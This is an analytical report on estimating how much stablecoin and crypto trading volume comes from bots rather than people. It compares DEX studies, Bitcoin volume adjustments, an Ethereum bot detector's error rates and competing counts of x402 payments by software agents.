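The table shows the result for June 2026 on Ethereum and compatible chains. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

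| | Machine-pattern addresses | Middle tier | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 7,200 (0.17%) | about 250,000 (6%) | about 4 million (94%) |
| Share of volume | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Average volume per address | $11–14 million | $160,000–190,000 | $2,300–2,700 |

The averages are estimates from Curtis's other figures. These chains had about 185 million trades under $1,000 in June, and the average trade was $700, so their total volume was at least $130 billion. Crystal's total for all chains was below $200 billion, and Solana accounted for at least $43 billion of that, which leaves at most $157 billion for these chains.

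On Solana, 224 addresses moved 58% of the volume.

Crystal doesn't publish its cut-offs, but 7,200 is also the number of addresses that Curtis says traded more than 2,000 times in a month. Crystal therefore probably identifies machines by trade count alone and uses the other signals only to describe them. Two thousand trades a month is one every 22 minutes, day and night. This threshold is a better test of automation than Visa's activity threshold because it has no dollar limit.

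Crystal's count misses quieter bots. Of the 100 addresses that Zheng and colleagues took from Trojan, the Telegram trading service, at least half sent fewer than 1,400 transactions in a month. Most of the activity in their cluster was on a single venue, Pump.fun. Crystal's signals would put many of these addresses in the middle tier, although customers may have requested some of the trades by hand.

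Arbitrage bots can also look less active than they are. In the largest group of arbitrage addresses that Zheng and colleagues identified, 85% succeeded in fewer than a fifth of their attempts. A failed transaction trades nothing, so a bot that sends 5,000 transactions may complete fewer than 1,000. Patterns of inactivity, which Crystal doesn't list as a signal, could help to find such bots. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) found that these patterns differ between bots and people.

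The middle tier is the largest source of uncertainty. It could include active traders, people moving money between DeFi services, and bots that trade a few dozen times a day. If bots made all of its trades, the machine share on these chains would be 93% instead of 63%.

Curtis also describes a class of professionals, such as market makers and bridges, that is distinct from the middle tier. The market maker Wintermute trades more than $13 billion a month on Ethereum-type chains, almost certainly in far more than 2,000 trades. It ranks second there, behind one anonymous address, so the two account for at least a sixth of the volume.

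### Three kinds of machine

Arbitrage bots trade thousands to millions of times a month, usually a few hundred dollars at a time, across about a dozen venues. Individuals trade anything from tens of dollars to a few thousand at a time, so the size of a trade is weak evidence of who made it.

The busiest addresses do about 90% of their volume against volatile assets, such as ether, rather than other stablecoins. Curtis concludes that the apparent speculation is overwhelmingly arbitrage and market making. That is reasonable for the total, but individuals also do about 70% of their volume against volatile assets, a smaller share than the bots do but still most of their trading.

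Aggregators, such as Jupiter on Solana and 1inch on Ethereum, search many pools for the best price. They often split one customer's order between several pools or send it through an intermediate coin.

Proprietary market makers, also called proprietary AMMs or propAMMs, trade with their operator's own money. Many have no website, and orders reach them through aggregators. BisonFi opened on Solana in December 2025 and within months was handling a large share of the chain's stablecoin trading.

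In *Active Liquidity On Chain*, Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis (2026) explain the advantage of this design. An ordinary pool changes its price only when someone trades, so when the price moves elsewhere, arbitrage bots can buy from the pool at the old price. A proprietary market maker can change its quoted price by sending a small transaction. On Solana, this update takes at most about 4% of the computation of a trade, which makes constant repricing practical. Over the year to August 2026, these market makers averaged $1.12 billion a day in trades between USDC and SOL, Solana's own coin, compared with $292 million for ordinary pools.

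Solmaz and colleagues found proprietary market makers on Base from October 2025 and on Monad, a newer blockchain, from April 2026. In the three months to August 2026, these traders accounted for 10.9% of the volume in the main trading pair on Base and 45.7% on Monad, excluding venues that match individual orders. Curtis calls them "a Solana story" because only Solana makes computation cheap enough, but this is now out of date.

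Curtis puts proprietary market makers at about 18% of stablecoin DEX volume, but this can't be added to the 63% for machine-pattern addresses. The first share is measured by venue and the second by the address that came there to trade, so a bot's trade with BisonFi counts towards both. A smart contract carries out every DEX trade, so at least one side is always a program, and the useful question is who or what placed the order.

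### A person's order, executed by a machine

Aggregators make that question harder. In an example from Allium's documentation, someone uses an aggregator to swap $1,000 of SOL for another token, and the aggregator goes through USDC. The first pool exchanges the SOL for USDC, and the second exchanges the USDC for the token. A table of individual pool trades shows two trades worth about $2,000 in total, both involving a stablecoin, although the person neither started nor finished with one.

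The apparent trader depends on which column an analyst reads. In Dune's *dex.trades*, the "taker" column may show a contract, such as the aggregator's, while "tx_from" shows the account that sent the transaction. That table has one row for every pool an order passes through, whereas Dune's *dex_aggregator.trades* has a single row for the order the customer intended.

| Method of counting | Apparent trader | Trades | Volume |
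|---|---|---|---|
| Pool trades, by taker | Possibly the aggregator's contract | 2 | $2,000 |
| Pool trades, by sending account | The person | 2 | $2,000 |
| Aggregator orders, by sending account | The person | 1 | $1,000 |

If Crystal counted by taker, orders from thousands of people using an aggregator could look like the activity of one very busy machine, the aggregator's contract. Curtis doesn't say which column the study used, but lists aggregators among the machines, which suggests that at least some customers' orders were counted as machine activity. Counting by sending account would fix most of this, but some aggregators have a third party send the transaction for the customer.

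Splitting also inflates the number of trades and venues. If an aggregator divides each order among five pools, a person needs only 400 orders a month, about 13 a day, to reach 2,000 trades.

Financial regulators have had to decide whether such trades are automated. The FCA's *algorithmic trading*, an entry in the British regulator's handbook, defines the term as trading in which an algorithm sets some part of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. It excludes systems that only route orders to venues. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2022), includes tools that split an order into smaller parts before executing it. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* gives the detailed British rule, under which human intervention is "limited" if an automated system makes a decision at any stage, from starting an order to executing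 it.

By that standard, an aggregator that splits a person's order is trading algorithmically. The standard suits regulators, who need to supervise software that could malfunction no matter who started the trade, but not a count of how much trading people do. A person who approves a swap has decided what to trade, how much and when, and the aggregator only finds a price. A machine executes every step, but the trade isn't automated in the sense of a program acting without a person's approval.

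Proprietary market makers have a financial reason to tell the two kinds of order apart, and most give aggregator orders better prices. Solmaz and colleagues compared what traders would lose by buying and then immediately selling at the six largest on Solana. At HumidiFi, the median loss on $10,000 was 9 cents for orders from aggregators and 86 cents for others. Four of the other five also charged aggregator orders less. This suggests aggregator orders are less likely to come from bots exploiting an outdated price.

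But bots use aggregators too. Zheng and colleagues found one group of 12 arbitrage addresses that did most of their trading through Jupiter, so moving all aggregator orders from "machine" to "human" would overcorrect.

Solmaz and colleagues also tried to identify ordinary customers without looking at addresses. They counted trades made while the price on an outside exchange moved by less than 0.01% over about six seconds. Such trades made up 32% of volume at Solana's proprietary market makers and 9% at ordinary pools, which is consistent with aggregators sending many customers' orders to the market makers. Neither figure is an estimate of people's share of volume. A slow bot could pass the test, and many trades by ordinary customers would fail it, because SOL's price typically moves about 0.03% in six seconds at the volatility they report.

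How much this affects Crystal's 63% is unknown, because Curtis doesn't publish the aggregators' part of it. If aggregators made up a quarter of that 63% and people had placed all of those orders, the machine share would fall to about 47%, still the largest of any group, and the individuals' share would rise from 7% to as much as 23%.

### A steady share and one sharp dip

Curtis finds that machines accounted for about 65% of volume across Solana and the Ethereum-type chains throughout the 18 months, except in June 2025, when their share fell to about 43%. Curtis attributes the dip to rising prices and a wave of retail trading.

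If machines had traded as much as usual that month, everyone else's volume would have had to rise about two and a half times to produce such a dip. A Binance programme called Alpha is a good candidate for the cause. *Can Binance Smart Chain Sustain Its Roaring Comeback?*, by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, describes how the programme gave customers points for buying certain tokens. The points gave customers free or early access to tokens, and trading volume helped determine how many they earned.

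The effect was large. Jaupi, in *PancakeSwap Hits Record $325 Billion in Monthly Volume*, reports that PancakeSwap, the main DEX on Binance's blockchain, handled $529 billion in the second quarter of 2025, including $325 billion in June. The June figure was more than three times the monthly average for April and May. The Block's *PancakeSwap maintains lead as largest DEX by spot volume in July* reports that DEX trading also reached a record 27.9% of centralised exchange volume in June, and links PancakeSwap's surge partly to Alpha.

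Galaxy thinks the points encouraged wash trading and bot activity by large traders. On 17 June Binance stopped using volume as a main factor, and activity soon fell to less than half its peak.

Other rewards remained. On the same day, Bedrock (2025), a DeFi project, began refunding fees on trades between its token and USDT. According to its press release, 341,000 traders generated $13.2 billion of volume in five days, an average of about $38,700 each. The 50 largest traders accounted for less than 2% of the volume. Someone could reach the average with 39 trades of $1,000, far too few for Crystal to classify them as a bot.

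So people and programs trading for rewards from many addresses probably caused much of the dip. Some were surely ordinary customers, as Curtis suggests. But a farm of automated wallets that each traded a few dozen times would also have lowered Crystal's machine share, so the true automated share may have fallen by much less than 22 points, or even risen.

The dip helps explain why other series show automation rising. CEX.io's bot share for Ethereum DEXs passed 73% in August 2025, its highest level of the year, according to The Defiant's *Spot ETH Trades Hit Record $519 Billion in August* (2025). Crystal's share was recovering from its June low at about the same time, so both series would show a rise if measured from mid-2025. CEX.io's figure also covers only Ethereum and includes every token traded there.

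CEX.io's broader series, which has risen since 2024, measures stablecoin transfers, whether or not they involve a trade. Liquidity deposits and withdrawals can raise the automated share in that series without adding a trade that Crystal would count. Automation may therefore have grown in transfers while staying level in trading.

Curtis goes too far in concluding from the steady share that rising volume is evidence of more machines rather than more people. If volume doubles while the machine share stays at 65%, everyone else's volume doubles too. That needn't mean more people are trading, since the same people may be trading more, but a constant share gives no reason to attribute the whole increase to bots.

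The average trade shrank between January 2025 and June 2026, from about $2,940 to $700 on Ethereum-type chains and from $1,550 to $380 on Solana. Total volume dropped about 70% from its peak in late 2025, but the number of trades held up. Aggregators and fast trading programs were splitting the money into smaller trades. The aggregator 0x routed more than two million trades with a median size of about $10, so a rise in small trades isn't good evidence of more small customers.

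The number of addresses making more than 2,000 trades a month rose from about 2,700 in early 2025 to a peak near 12,000, then fell to 7,200. Some of this growth may come from orders being split across more pools, which can push an address past 2,000 trades even if it places no more orders than before.

Ethereum itself is an exception to the pattern of small trades. Trades above $100,000 account for about 56% of the volume there, although they are fewer than 1% of all trades.

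### Differences between coins

On Ethereum-type chains in June 2026, machine-pattern addresses accounted for about 70% of trading in USDC and 59% in USDT. CEX.io also finds more bot activity in USDC than in USDT, but with a wider gap. Crystal's gap may be narrower partly because it counts only trades, leaving out the ordinary USDT transfers that make up most of Tron's volume. Dune likewise describes USDC as mainly a trading coin and USDT as mainly a payment coin.

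The differences are greater among smaller coins. Bots accounted for about 82% of the trading in USD1, issued by World Liberty, and about 80% in EURC, Circle's euro coin. Curtis attributes the EURC figure to arbitrage between euros and dollars. So a rise in either coin's DEX volume is weak evidence of new users.

For Ripple's RLUSD and the decentralised coin DAI, the machine share was only about 17%. Individuals did about a third of the trading, which leaves roughly half for the middle tier. Individuals have a larger share in these coins than in the others, but Crystal's method can't establish that people do most of the trading. The middle tier also dominates trading in Ethena's USDe, where Curtis identifies many of the traders as people seeking a return from DeFi services.

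Crystal also publishes an "organic share", which readers could easily confuse with these percentages. *Only 26% of stablecoin volume is genuine* (Curtis, 2026) reports it for all stablecoin transfers in one week of spring 2026. The measure excludes DeFi activity, exchange routing and issuers' operations, whether people or programs carried them out. The coin A7A5 has an organic share of 100% because its volume includes no DeFi activity, and the figure would be the same if programs sent every transfer. Subtracting the organic share from 100% therefore doesn't give the machine share.

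The 26% also conflicts with the article's own breakdown, which lists $109.8 billion of genuine transfers for USDC and $156.6 billion for USDT, or $266 billion together. All other coins account for only about $64 billion of the $2.14 trillion total. Even if all of that were genuine, the sum would be $330 billion, or 15% of the total, well short of the $565 billion that Curtis reports. The mistake doesn't directly affect the DEX study, but it is a good reason to treat Crystal's figures as approximate.

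### Where the bots' money goes

Curtis also traced where the busiest bots send their coins. About half of the money goes to DEX pools and the contracts that route trades, and another quarter goes to other automated contracts. About 15% goes to deposit addresses at Coinbase, Binance, OKX and Bybit. Most of the rest goes to bridges, lending services and the contract that destroys and reissues USDC when a bot moves it to another blockchain.

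A bot that buys ether cheaply on a centralised exchange and sells it for USDC on a DEX has to send the USDC back before it can repeat the trade. The same money can make this trip many times, and each deposit counts again, so the 15 cents doesn't represent operators cashing out profit.

Most of the money could still leave the blockchain, even though the share is small. If each dollar had a 15% chance of going to one of these exchanges every time a bot sent it, it would get there after fewer than seven transfers on average, which a busy bot could make within minutes. The true share may also be higher, because Crystal can count only deposit addresses that it has linked to an exchange.

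## Bitcoin and Ethereum: earlier estimates and a test against known bots

Of the estimates so far, only Allium's labels come with an error rate, and outsiders can't check it. Academic researchers have published more of their methods. Researchers studying Bitcoin found that most of its volume was inflated, though not by bots. A team studying Ethereum measured how often a bot detector misclassifies an address.

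### Bitcoin's spurious 90%

*Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) found that 90% of Bitcoin's on-chain volume had no economic meaning. Coin Metrics had earlier put the share at up to two-thirds of a day's activity, as Bloomberg reported in *Up to Two-Thirds of Bitcoin Transactions Have No Economic Value*. The 90% figure also appeared in headlines about Visa's stablecoin data for April 2024, but the causes are different.

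One cause is the change that Bitcoin payments return to the sender. The ledger records each amount an address receives separately instead of storing a balance, and the owner can only spend each amount whole. In Makarov and Schoar's example, an address has received 5, 7 and 10 bitcoins, and its owner wants to send 8. The owner's wallet software can spend the 10 and return 2 as change, or spend all three amounts and return 14. The ledger shows 10 bitcoins of volume in the first case and 22 in the second, for the same payment of 8.

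The other cause is what Makarov and Schoar call peeling chains. Many wallets send change to a new address, make the next payment from there, and send the remaining change to another new address. Criminals do this to hide where money came from, but exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken do it routinely, as do mining pools, which share out the bitcoins their members earn by adding blocks.

One payout by the mining pool AntPool started with 100 bitcoins at a single address. The pool paid 100 miners and sent the change to a new address, from which it paid 20 more. It continued this way for another 152 steps, until the last two miners shared 0.002 bitcoins. If the balance had fallen evenly, the ledger would show about 7,750 bitcoins of volume for 100 bitcoins of pay.

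To remove this inflation, Makarov and Schoar treated all addresses that spend together in one transaction as having the same owner. They then discarded transfers from an owner to itself and traced money in short-lived addresses back to its source. In the simplest case, a short-lived address receives money once and sends all of it on in one transaction within a week. Short-lived addresses accounted for about 57% of volume, which leaves roughly a third for transfers within one owner's addresses and 10% for real transfers.

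The 10% estimate could be too high, because owners who never combine their addresses look like several people. It could also be too low, because the method misses some real transfers. If someone buys bitcoins on an exchange and spends them all at a shop three days later, the method counts one transfer, from the exchange to the shop, instead of two. The simplest short-lived addresses carried 53% of volume. If a fifth of that was real, the real share would be about 21%.

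Neither figure measures bot activity. AntPool surely used a program for its payout, but the method removes only the extra steps and keeps the 100 bitcoins of pay, which is just as automated. It also removes the change from payments that people made by hand. The problem doesn't affect most stablecoin transfers, because Ethereum and Solana store balances, so a person with $22 of USDC who sends $8 creates a transfer of $8.

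Makarov and Schoar attribute less than 3% of real Bitcoin volume to illegal trade, scams and gambling combined, while a 2019 study by Foley and colleagues estimated that more than 46% of transactions were illegal. Makarov and Schoar give two main reasons for the gap. Foley and colleagues left out exchange flows, which make up most real volume, and they classed an address as illegal if it dealt mostly with other illegal addresses, a rule that also captured short-lived addresses. An estimate of bot activity that excludes exchanges, or that spreads labels from one address to the next, could be wrong for the same reasons.

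Makarov and Schoar kept the 90% figure in their April 2022 revision, where they call it a share of "nominal transaction volume". Their data end in mid-2021, so the figure is now historical.

### 270 labelled addresses on Ethereum

In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer took every externally owned address that sent a transaction in two consecutive blocks of September 2022. Two people independently labelled each of the 270 addresses as a bot or a human, and a third settled the 31 disagreements. The final set had 137 bots and 133 humans.

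Bots made up 51% of the sampled addresses. That figure is closer to a share of activity than a share of all Ethereum addresses, because an address that sent something in every block was certain to be sampled, while one that sent a single transaction during the 100,000 blocks under study had a 1 in 50,000 chance.

The definition is also wide. An address is a bot if a program has ever sent even one transaction from it without human oversight, so a person who once ran a script counts as a bot from then on. The study sorts bots into seven categories, with 24 subcategories:

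- MEV bots
- wallets run by centralised exchanges
- bots that trade or supply coins on DEXs
- bots that trade or create NFTs (unique digital tokens)
- bots that play blockchain games for rewards
- general-purpose bots, including those that make routine payments
- automated addresses with no clear purpose

Exchange wallets seem to have been the most common type of bot. When the researchers grouped the addresses by behaviour, about 77 of the 137 bots fell into two groups in which exchange wallets were the main type. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 51% as a figure for trading programs.

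The researchers then trained several models to tell bots from humans, using 83 features of each address. Some features reflect human habits, such as sleeping and preferring round amounts. To measure sleep, the researchers split an address's history into two-day periods, found the longest gap between transactions in each, and averaged those gaps.

The five most influential features were how evenly an address's activity was spread over the hours of the day, its number of transactions per block, its frequency while active, the highest fee rate it paid, and the sleep measure. None of them is an amount of money, which is further evidence that Visa's $10 million limit is a poor test of automation. In the model, both very high and very low frequencies were signs of a bot, but a limit on the number of transactions can catch only the busy ones.

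One of the best models, a random forest of 400 decision trees, classified 83% of addresses correctly. It found 77% of the bots, and 87% of the addresses it flagged were bots. These figures mean that the model wrongly flagged about 16 of the 133 humans and correctly classified the other 88%.

Even this accuracy may be overstated. The labels are the annotators' judgements, not records from the operators, and the annotators disagreed on 11% of the addresses. They also looked at statistics and graphs of each address's activity, so the model may partly have learned to reproduce their judgements.

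### What the errors do to a measured share

A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of bots it finds, here 0.77. Its specificity is the proportion of humans it clears, here 0.88. The share of addresses it flags is made up of the bots it finds and the humans it gets wrong:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

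true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the model flagged half of all addresses, the true share would be (0.50 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.88 − 1), or 0.38 / 0.65, which is 58%.

| Measured bot share | Corrected bot share |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 70% | 89% |
| 77% | 100% |

This detector overstates the bot share when bots are rare and understates it when they are common. The correction is uncertain because the sample has only 270 addresses. The study's confidence interval for sensitivity is 0.68 to 0.86, and that range alone would correct a measured 50% to between 51% and 68%.

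The errors matter most when bots are a tiny minority. Crystal found 7,200 machine-pattern addresses among about 4.3 million traders. If those were the only bots, the model would correctly flag about 5,500 of them and wrongly flag about 510,000 people, so almost 99% of the traders it flagged would be human.

These error rates can't be used to correct CEX.io's 76%. They come from a different detector and apply to addresses, while CEX.io measures dollar volume, which depends heavily on a few large senders. The correction also assumes that the addresses being measured resemble those in the test, but the two-block sample had a far higher share of busy addresses than Ethereum as a whole.

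### Later counts on layer-2 networks and Solana

More recent studies count transactions instead of addresses. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) looked for transactions whose only effect on the blockchain is that the sender pays a fee. They covered Ethereum and two layer-2 networks, Optimism and Base, from September 2023 to July 2025. These layer-2 networks process transactions separately and periodically record the results on Ethereum.

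The study also identifies MEV bots from their successful trades and counts their failed attempts. Dividing those counts by the total number of transactions gives a minimum for the automated share.

| | Ethereum | Optimism | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 837 million | 502 million | 3.26 billion |
| Transactions with no effect | 2.6% | 24% | 37% |
| Sent to identified MEV bots' contracts | 0.3% | 19% | 22% |
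| Those bots' success rate | 72% | 5% | 2% |

The networks differ because their bots find trades in different ways. On Ethereum, bots can watch pending transactions and use services that drop a failing trade before it reaches a block. Optimism and Base keep pending transactions private and charge very low fees. Many bots there therefore send a transaction that checks for a profit when it runs and stops if there isn't one. On Base, these bots failed about 50 times for every success.

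The 22% figure for Base counts only one kind of bot. Pahari and colleagues found eight more contracts there that received about 72 million transactions with no effect, which raises the minimum to about 25%. The 0.3% figure for Ethereum is even less complete, because annotators had classified half of the addresses active in 2022 as bots, many of them exchange wallets.

The share of transactions with no effect doesn't measure the share of bot activity either. On Ethereum, the identified MEV bots account for only 3% of these transactions. Many others are swaps that failed because the price moved, or repeated requests for a permission the user had already given. The researchers attribute the repeated requests to inefficient wallet software. About 16% are linked to address poisoning, a scam in which an attacker sends a worthless transfer from an address resembling one the victim has used, hoping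 the victim will later copy the attacker's address by mistake. Some of these transfers have a value of zero, so they increase the number of transfers but not the dollar volume.

Failed attempts move no coins, so bots can make up a much larger share of a network's transactions than of its transfers. If Visa's threshold counts only transactions that move stablecoins, a bot that succeeds 2% of the time could make 50,000 attempts a month without exceeding it.

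The number of swaps in a transaction may be a better clue for some bots. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) examined the contracts that use the most computation. The leading MEV contracts on Optimism typically made two or three swaps per trading transaction. Among the other contracts, at least 98% of trading transactions had exactly one swap. But those contracts included suspected bots that trade between a DEX and a centralised exchange. Only half of such a trade happens on the blockchain, so it looks like an ordinary swap.

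*Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough estimate for Solana. This earlier study by the group that later examined the 200 Solana bot addresses covers 2.9 billion transactions from August 2023 to July 2024, excluding the votes by which Solana's computers agree on new blocks. Overall, 52% of the transactions failed, compared with 58% of those sent by bots.

The overall failure rate is so close to the bots' rate that people can't have sent many of the transactions unless theirs failed nearly as often. Bots sent 89% of the total if people's transactions never failed, and 84% if a fifth of them failed. Both estimates assume that the bots' 58% failure rate is an average over all bot transactions and that the study sorted accounts correctly. They are shares of attempted transactions, so they can't be compared with Crystal's figure for Solana, which is a share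 of trading volume.

### Does a limit of 1,000 transactions find bots?

A search found no studies that test Visa's activity threshold on labelled bots and humans. The closest evidence is the later Solana study by Zheng and colleagues, who also collected a second set of addresses in February 2026. Each row below covers the top 100 addresses on a bot service's leaderboard.

| Service and month | Fewest transactions | Median | Most transactions |
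|---|---|---|---|
| SolanaMevBot (arbitrage), October 2025 | 5 | 2,121 | 6,742,370 |
| Trojan (trading), October 2025 | 64 | 1,366 | 28,274 |
| SolanaMevBot (arbitrage), February 2026 | 1 | 1,651.5 | 6,999,255 |
| Axiom (trading), February 2026 | 454 | 5,187 | 40,270 |

Every median is above 1,000, so a limit of 1,000 transactions a month would flag at least half of the addresses in each group. It would also miss at least one address in each group, so its sensitivity is between 50% and 99%. A limit of 2,000 would have flagged at least half of the arbitrage addresses in October but no more than half in February.

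These results probably make the threshold look more effective than it is, because leaderboards over-represent busy addresses and the counts include transactions that involve no stablecoin. In the group that contained nearly all the Trojan addresses, only about 2% of transactions involved USDC. At that rate, a Trojan address with the median 1,366 transactions would have made about 24 USDC transactions. If Visa counts only stablecoin transactions, its limit of 1,000 would miss most of these bots.

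More complex rules can also go out of date. Zheng and colleagues grouped the October addresses by how often they traded, how often they succeeded, what fees they paid and how many coins they used. Of the 100 arbitrage addresses, 56 fell into groups typical of arbitrage. When the researchers applied the same groups to the February addresses, only 47 fell into the arbitrage groups, while 20 looked like ordinary trading bots and 33 fitted no group.

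The Solana data can't be used to estimate how many people the threshold wrongly removes, because every address in them belongs to a bot service. The Ethereum study includes 133 human addresses, and its data and code are public. Anyone could count how many of its humans and bots exceeded 1,000 transactions or $10 million in stablecoins over 30 days. This would give a first estimate of how often the threshold wrongly removes people and how often it misses bots. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, and many of its addresses may never have held a stablecoin, but Allium could run the same test on a much larger set.

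## x402: counting payments made by software agents

Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 as an open protocol that lets software pay for web resources in stablecoins. It is meant mainly for AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses the next action. Software makes x402 payments by design, so analysts want to find automated transfers here, whereas the filters in earlier sections try to remove them. The difficulty is telling real purchases from payments staged to inflate the numbers.

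### A one-cent purchase

Firecrawl, a company that extracts the contents of web pages for other programs, charges one cent per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) sets out the steps in an x402 payment. For a Firecrawl query they would be:

1. The program asks Firecrawl's server for a page.
2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the coin, the address to pay and a number that stops anyone reusing the payment.
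3. The program signs an authorisation to transfer one cent of USDC and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, usually an outside service, to check the signature and the payer's balance.
5. The server prepares the page and delivers it.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee, sometimes while the server is still working on step 5.

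No person approves the payment, though a person may well have set the task. Levine, an investor at the venture firm a16z crypto, paid $0.47 in total for the article's data from Allium, which sells through x402.

Only step 6 reaches the ledger. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same there as any other USDC transfer that the payer signs and someone else submits. Shops, trading venues and bridges also use such transfers, so the total depends on the analyst's rule for identifying x402 payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests several rules on Base for the 280 days to 23 June 2026.

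| What counts as x402 | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any USDC transfer submitted by an address that has ever submitted a signed transfer | – | $42.3 billion |
| Any signed USDC transfer | 140.3 million | $772 million |
| Signed USDC transfers submitted by a known x402 facilitator | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

The last rule keeps 97% of the signed transfers but only 6% of their value. It is the most sensible of the three, although it misses any facilitator that isn't on the list. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) applied a rule close to the second one to August 2026 data from five blockchains. One bridge contract on Arbitrum accounted for 88% of the $2.6 billion. The article explains this clearly, but someone who read only the headline would greatly overestimate x402 payments.

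### Raw and adjusted totals

The best-known adjusted figures come from Artemis, which excludes "gamed" transactions, meaning payments it judges to be self-dealing or wash trading. Visa, which commissioned and funded a joint report with Artemis, puts adjusted volume at $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions from x402's launch to 21 April 2026. The total had reached about $19 million by August, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

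TFTC, a Bitcoin news site, cites Coinbase's raw total for April 2026, and Copper's *Opening Bell* (2026) gives one for July. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) gives a raw total of payments on Base, Solana and Polygon, then removes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

| Publisher | Period | Payments | Value |
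|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, raw | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million |
| Artemis, adjusted | To 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Copper, raw | October 2025 to July 2026 | Nearly 200 million | $52 million |
| Artemis, adjusted | To August 2026 | – | About $19 million |
| TRM Labs, raw | To September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| TRM Labs, after three filters | To September 2026 | – | $25.6 million |

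If the first two rows cover the same payments, Artemis removed about a third of the transactions and 70% of the value. Its adjusted total then grew by roughly $1 million a month.

The Defiant reports that about 4,000 wallets made 90% of the adjusted spending, an average of around $4,300 each since the launch. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying addresses on Base alone, so those wallets are fewer than 1% of payers.

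Autumn figures are sparser and come mostly from small trackers. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) could link only $32,900 on Base to listed sellers in the 30 days to 12 October, using data that covered about 30% of calls. It also cites an outside count of $1.24 million passing through facilitators. That amount is about a millionth of Visa's latest 30-day figure for adjusted stablecoin volume.

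FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports a Chainalysis count of more than 138 million payments on Base up to September. That is only slightly more than Ling and colleagues counted by June, although Bitquery found 9.7 million signed transfers on Base in August alone. Chainalysis may use a narrower rule or older data. FintecDaily's total for all blockchains, 165 million payments worth over $50 million, matches Coinbase's April figure and is probably out of date.

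The number of payments rose in the summer. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million payments, worth $367,950, in the week of 17 August, the highest weekly count of the year so far. But Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, and a group of addresses on Polygon that made 5.7 million one-cent payments in August. At those rates, the wallet and the group would together have made about 3 million payments a week, about a third of the record weekly count.

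### Fourteen cents or a fraction of a cent?

Visa's totals for x402, $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, give an average payment of 14 cents. Its totals for the first few weeks of the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival that Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo launched in March 2026 with contributions from Visa, are about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions, or 22 cents each. Both averages contradict Visa's statement that the average payment on each protocol is "a fraction of a cent".

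Visa was most likely describing a typical payment and calling it the average. A few large payments can raise the mean far above the median, the middle payment when all are ranked by size. If 99 payments are 0.6 cents each and the hundredth is $13, the mean is about 14 cents and the median is 0.6 cents.

Visa's totals give an average of 14 cents per payment, but its page doesn't give a median. Bitquery's medians for August 2026 were 0.6 cents on Base, 1 cent on Polygon and 0.1 cents on Optimism, so "a fraction of a cent" is about right for a typical payment that month. It may be too low for the period Visa covers. FintecDaily reports that 87% of the payments in Chainalysis's count were between 0.01 and 10 cents, and that the most common range was 1 to 10 cents.

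Chainalysis found that payments of $1 or more make up 95% of the value on Base, according to both TFTC and crypto.news. The same skew explains how this can be true even though typical payments are tiny. In the example above, the single $13 payment is 96% of the value.

The finding is weak evidence for TFTC's view that agents are moving on to larger purchases. TFTC compares it with an earlier share of 49%, but dates that figure to early 2025, before x402 existed, so the starting point is unclear. Larger payments are also more likely to involve people. Bitquery found about $7 million passing through a merchant checkout on Base in August, in payments that averaged around $41. These payments use the same kind of signed transfer as x402 but look like ordinary shopping. If Chainalysis counted any of them, they would raise the above-$1 share without any agent spending more.

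### The surge of late 2025

Much of the total dates from a few weeks in autumn 2025, and little of that was software buying services. The first jump came in late October with the launch of PING, a memecoin (a token people buy mostly to speculate). Buyers paid through x402 to have new tokens created for them. Ling and colleagues put the jump at about 1.5 million payments a day on Base and attribute it to the incentive to collect tokens.

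In mid-November three wallets started paying themselves. They made 27.1 million such payments on Base, then all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. Copper attributes 44% of the $52 million raw total, or about $23 million, to wallets on Base paying themselves that month.

Meanwhile, fewer people or programs were taking part. Ling and colleagues counted 175,234 paying addresses on Base in October and 14,581 in January, while the average number of payments per address rose from 23 to 832.

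A filter for gaming would remove the self-payments but not necessarily the PING purchases, since that money went to someone else and may not have come back. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that Artemis's adjusted monthly volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025, about a third of the $15.0 million. Hodge finds that speculation, much of it resembling memecoin purchases, dominated late 2025, along with a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. So the adjusted total probably includes genuine purchases of speculative tokens, which are poor evidence that agents are buying data or computing.

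The surge probably also explains a widely repeated error. Bloomberg reported that AI agents had made $24 million in payments in 30 days, citing the protocol's website, x402.org. Levine found about $3 million in Allium's data for the same period and $1.6 million after applying Artemis's filter. ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* dates the period to 5 February to 7 March 2026.

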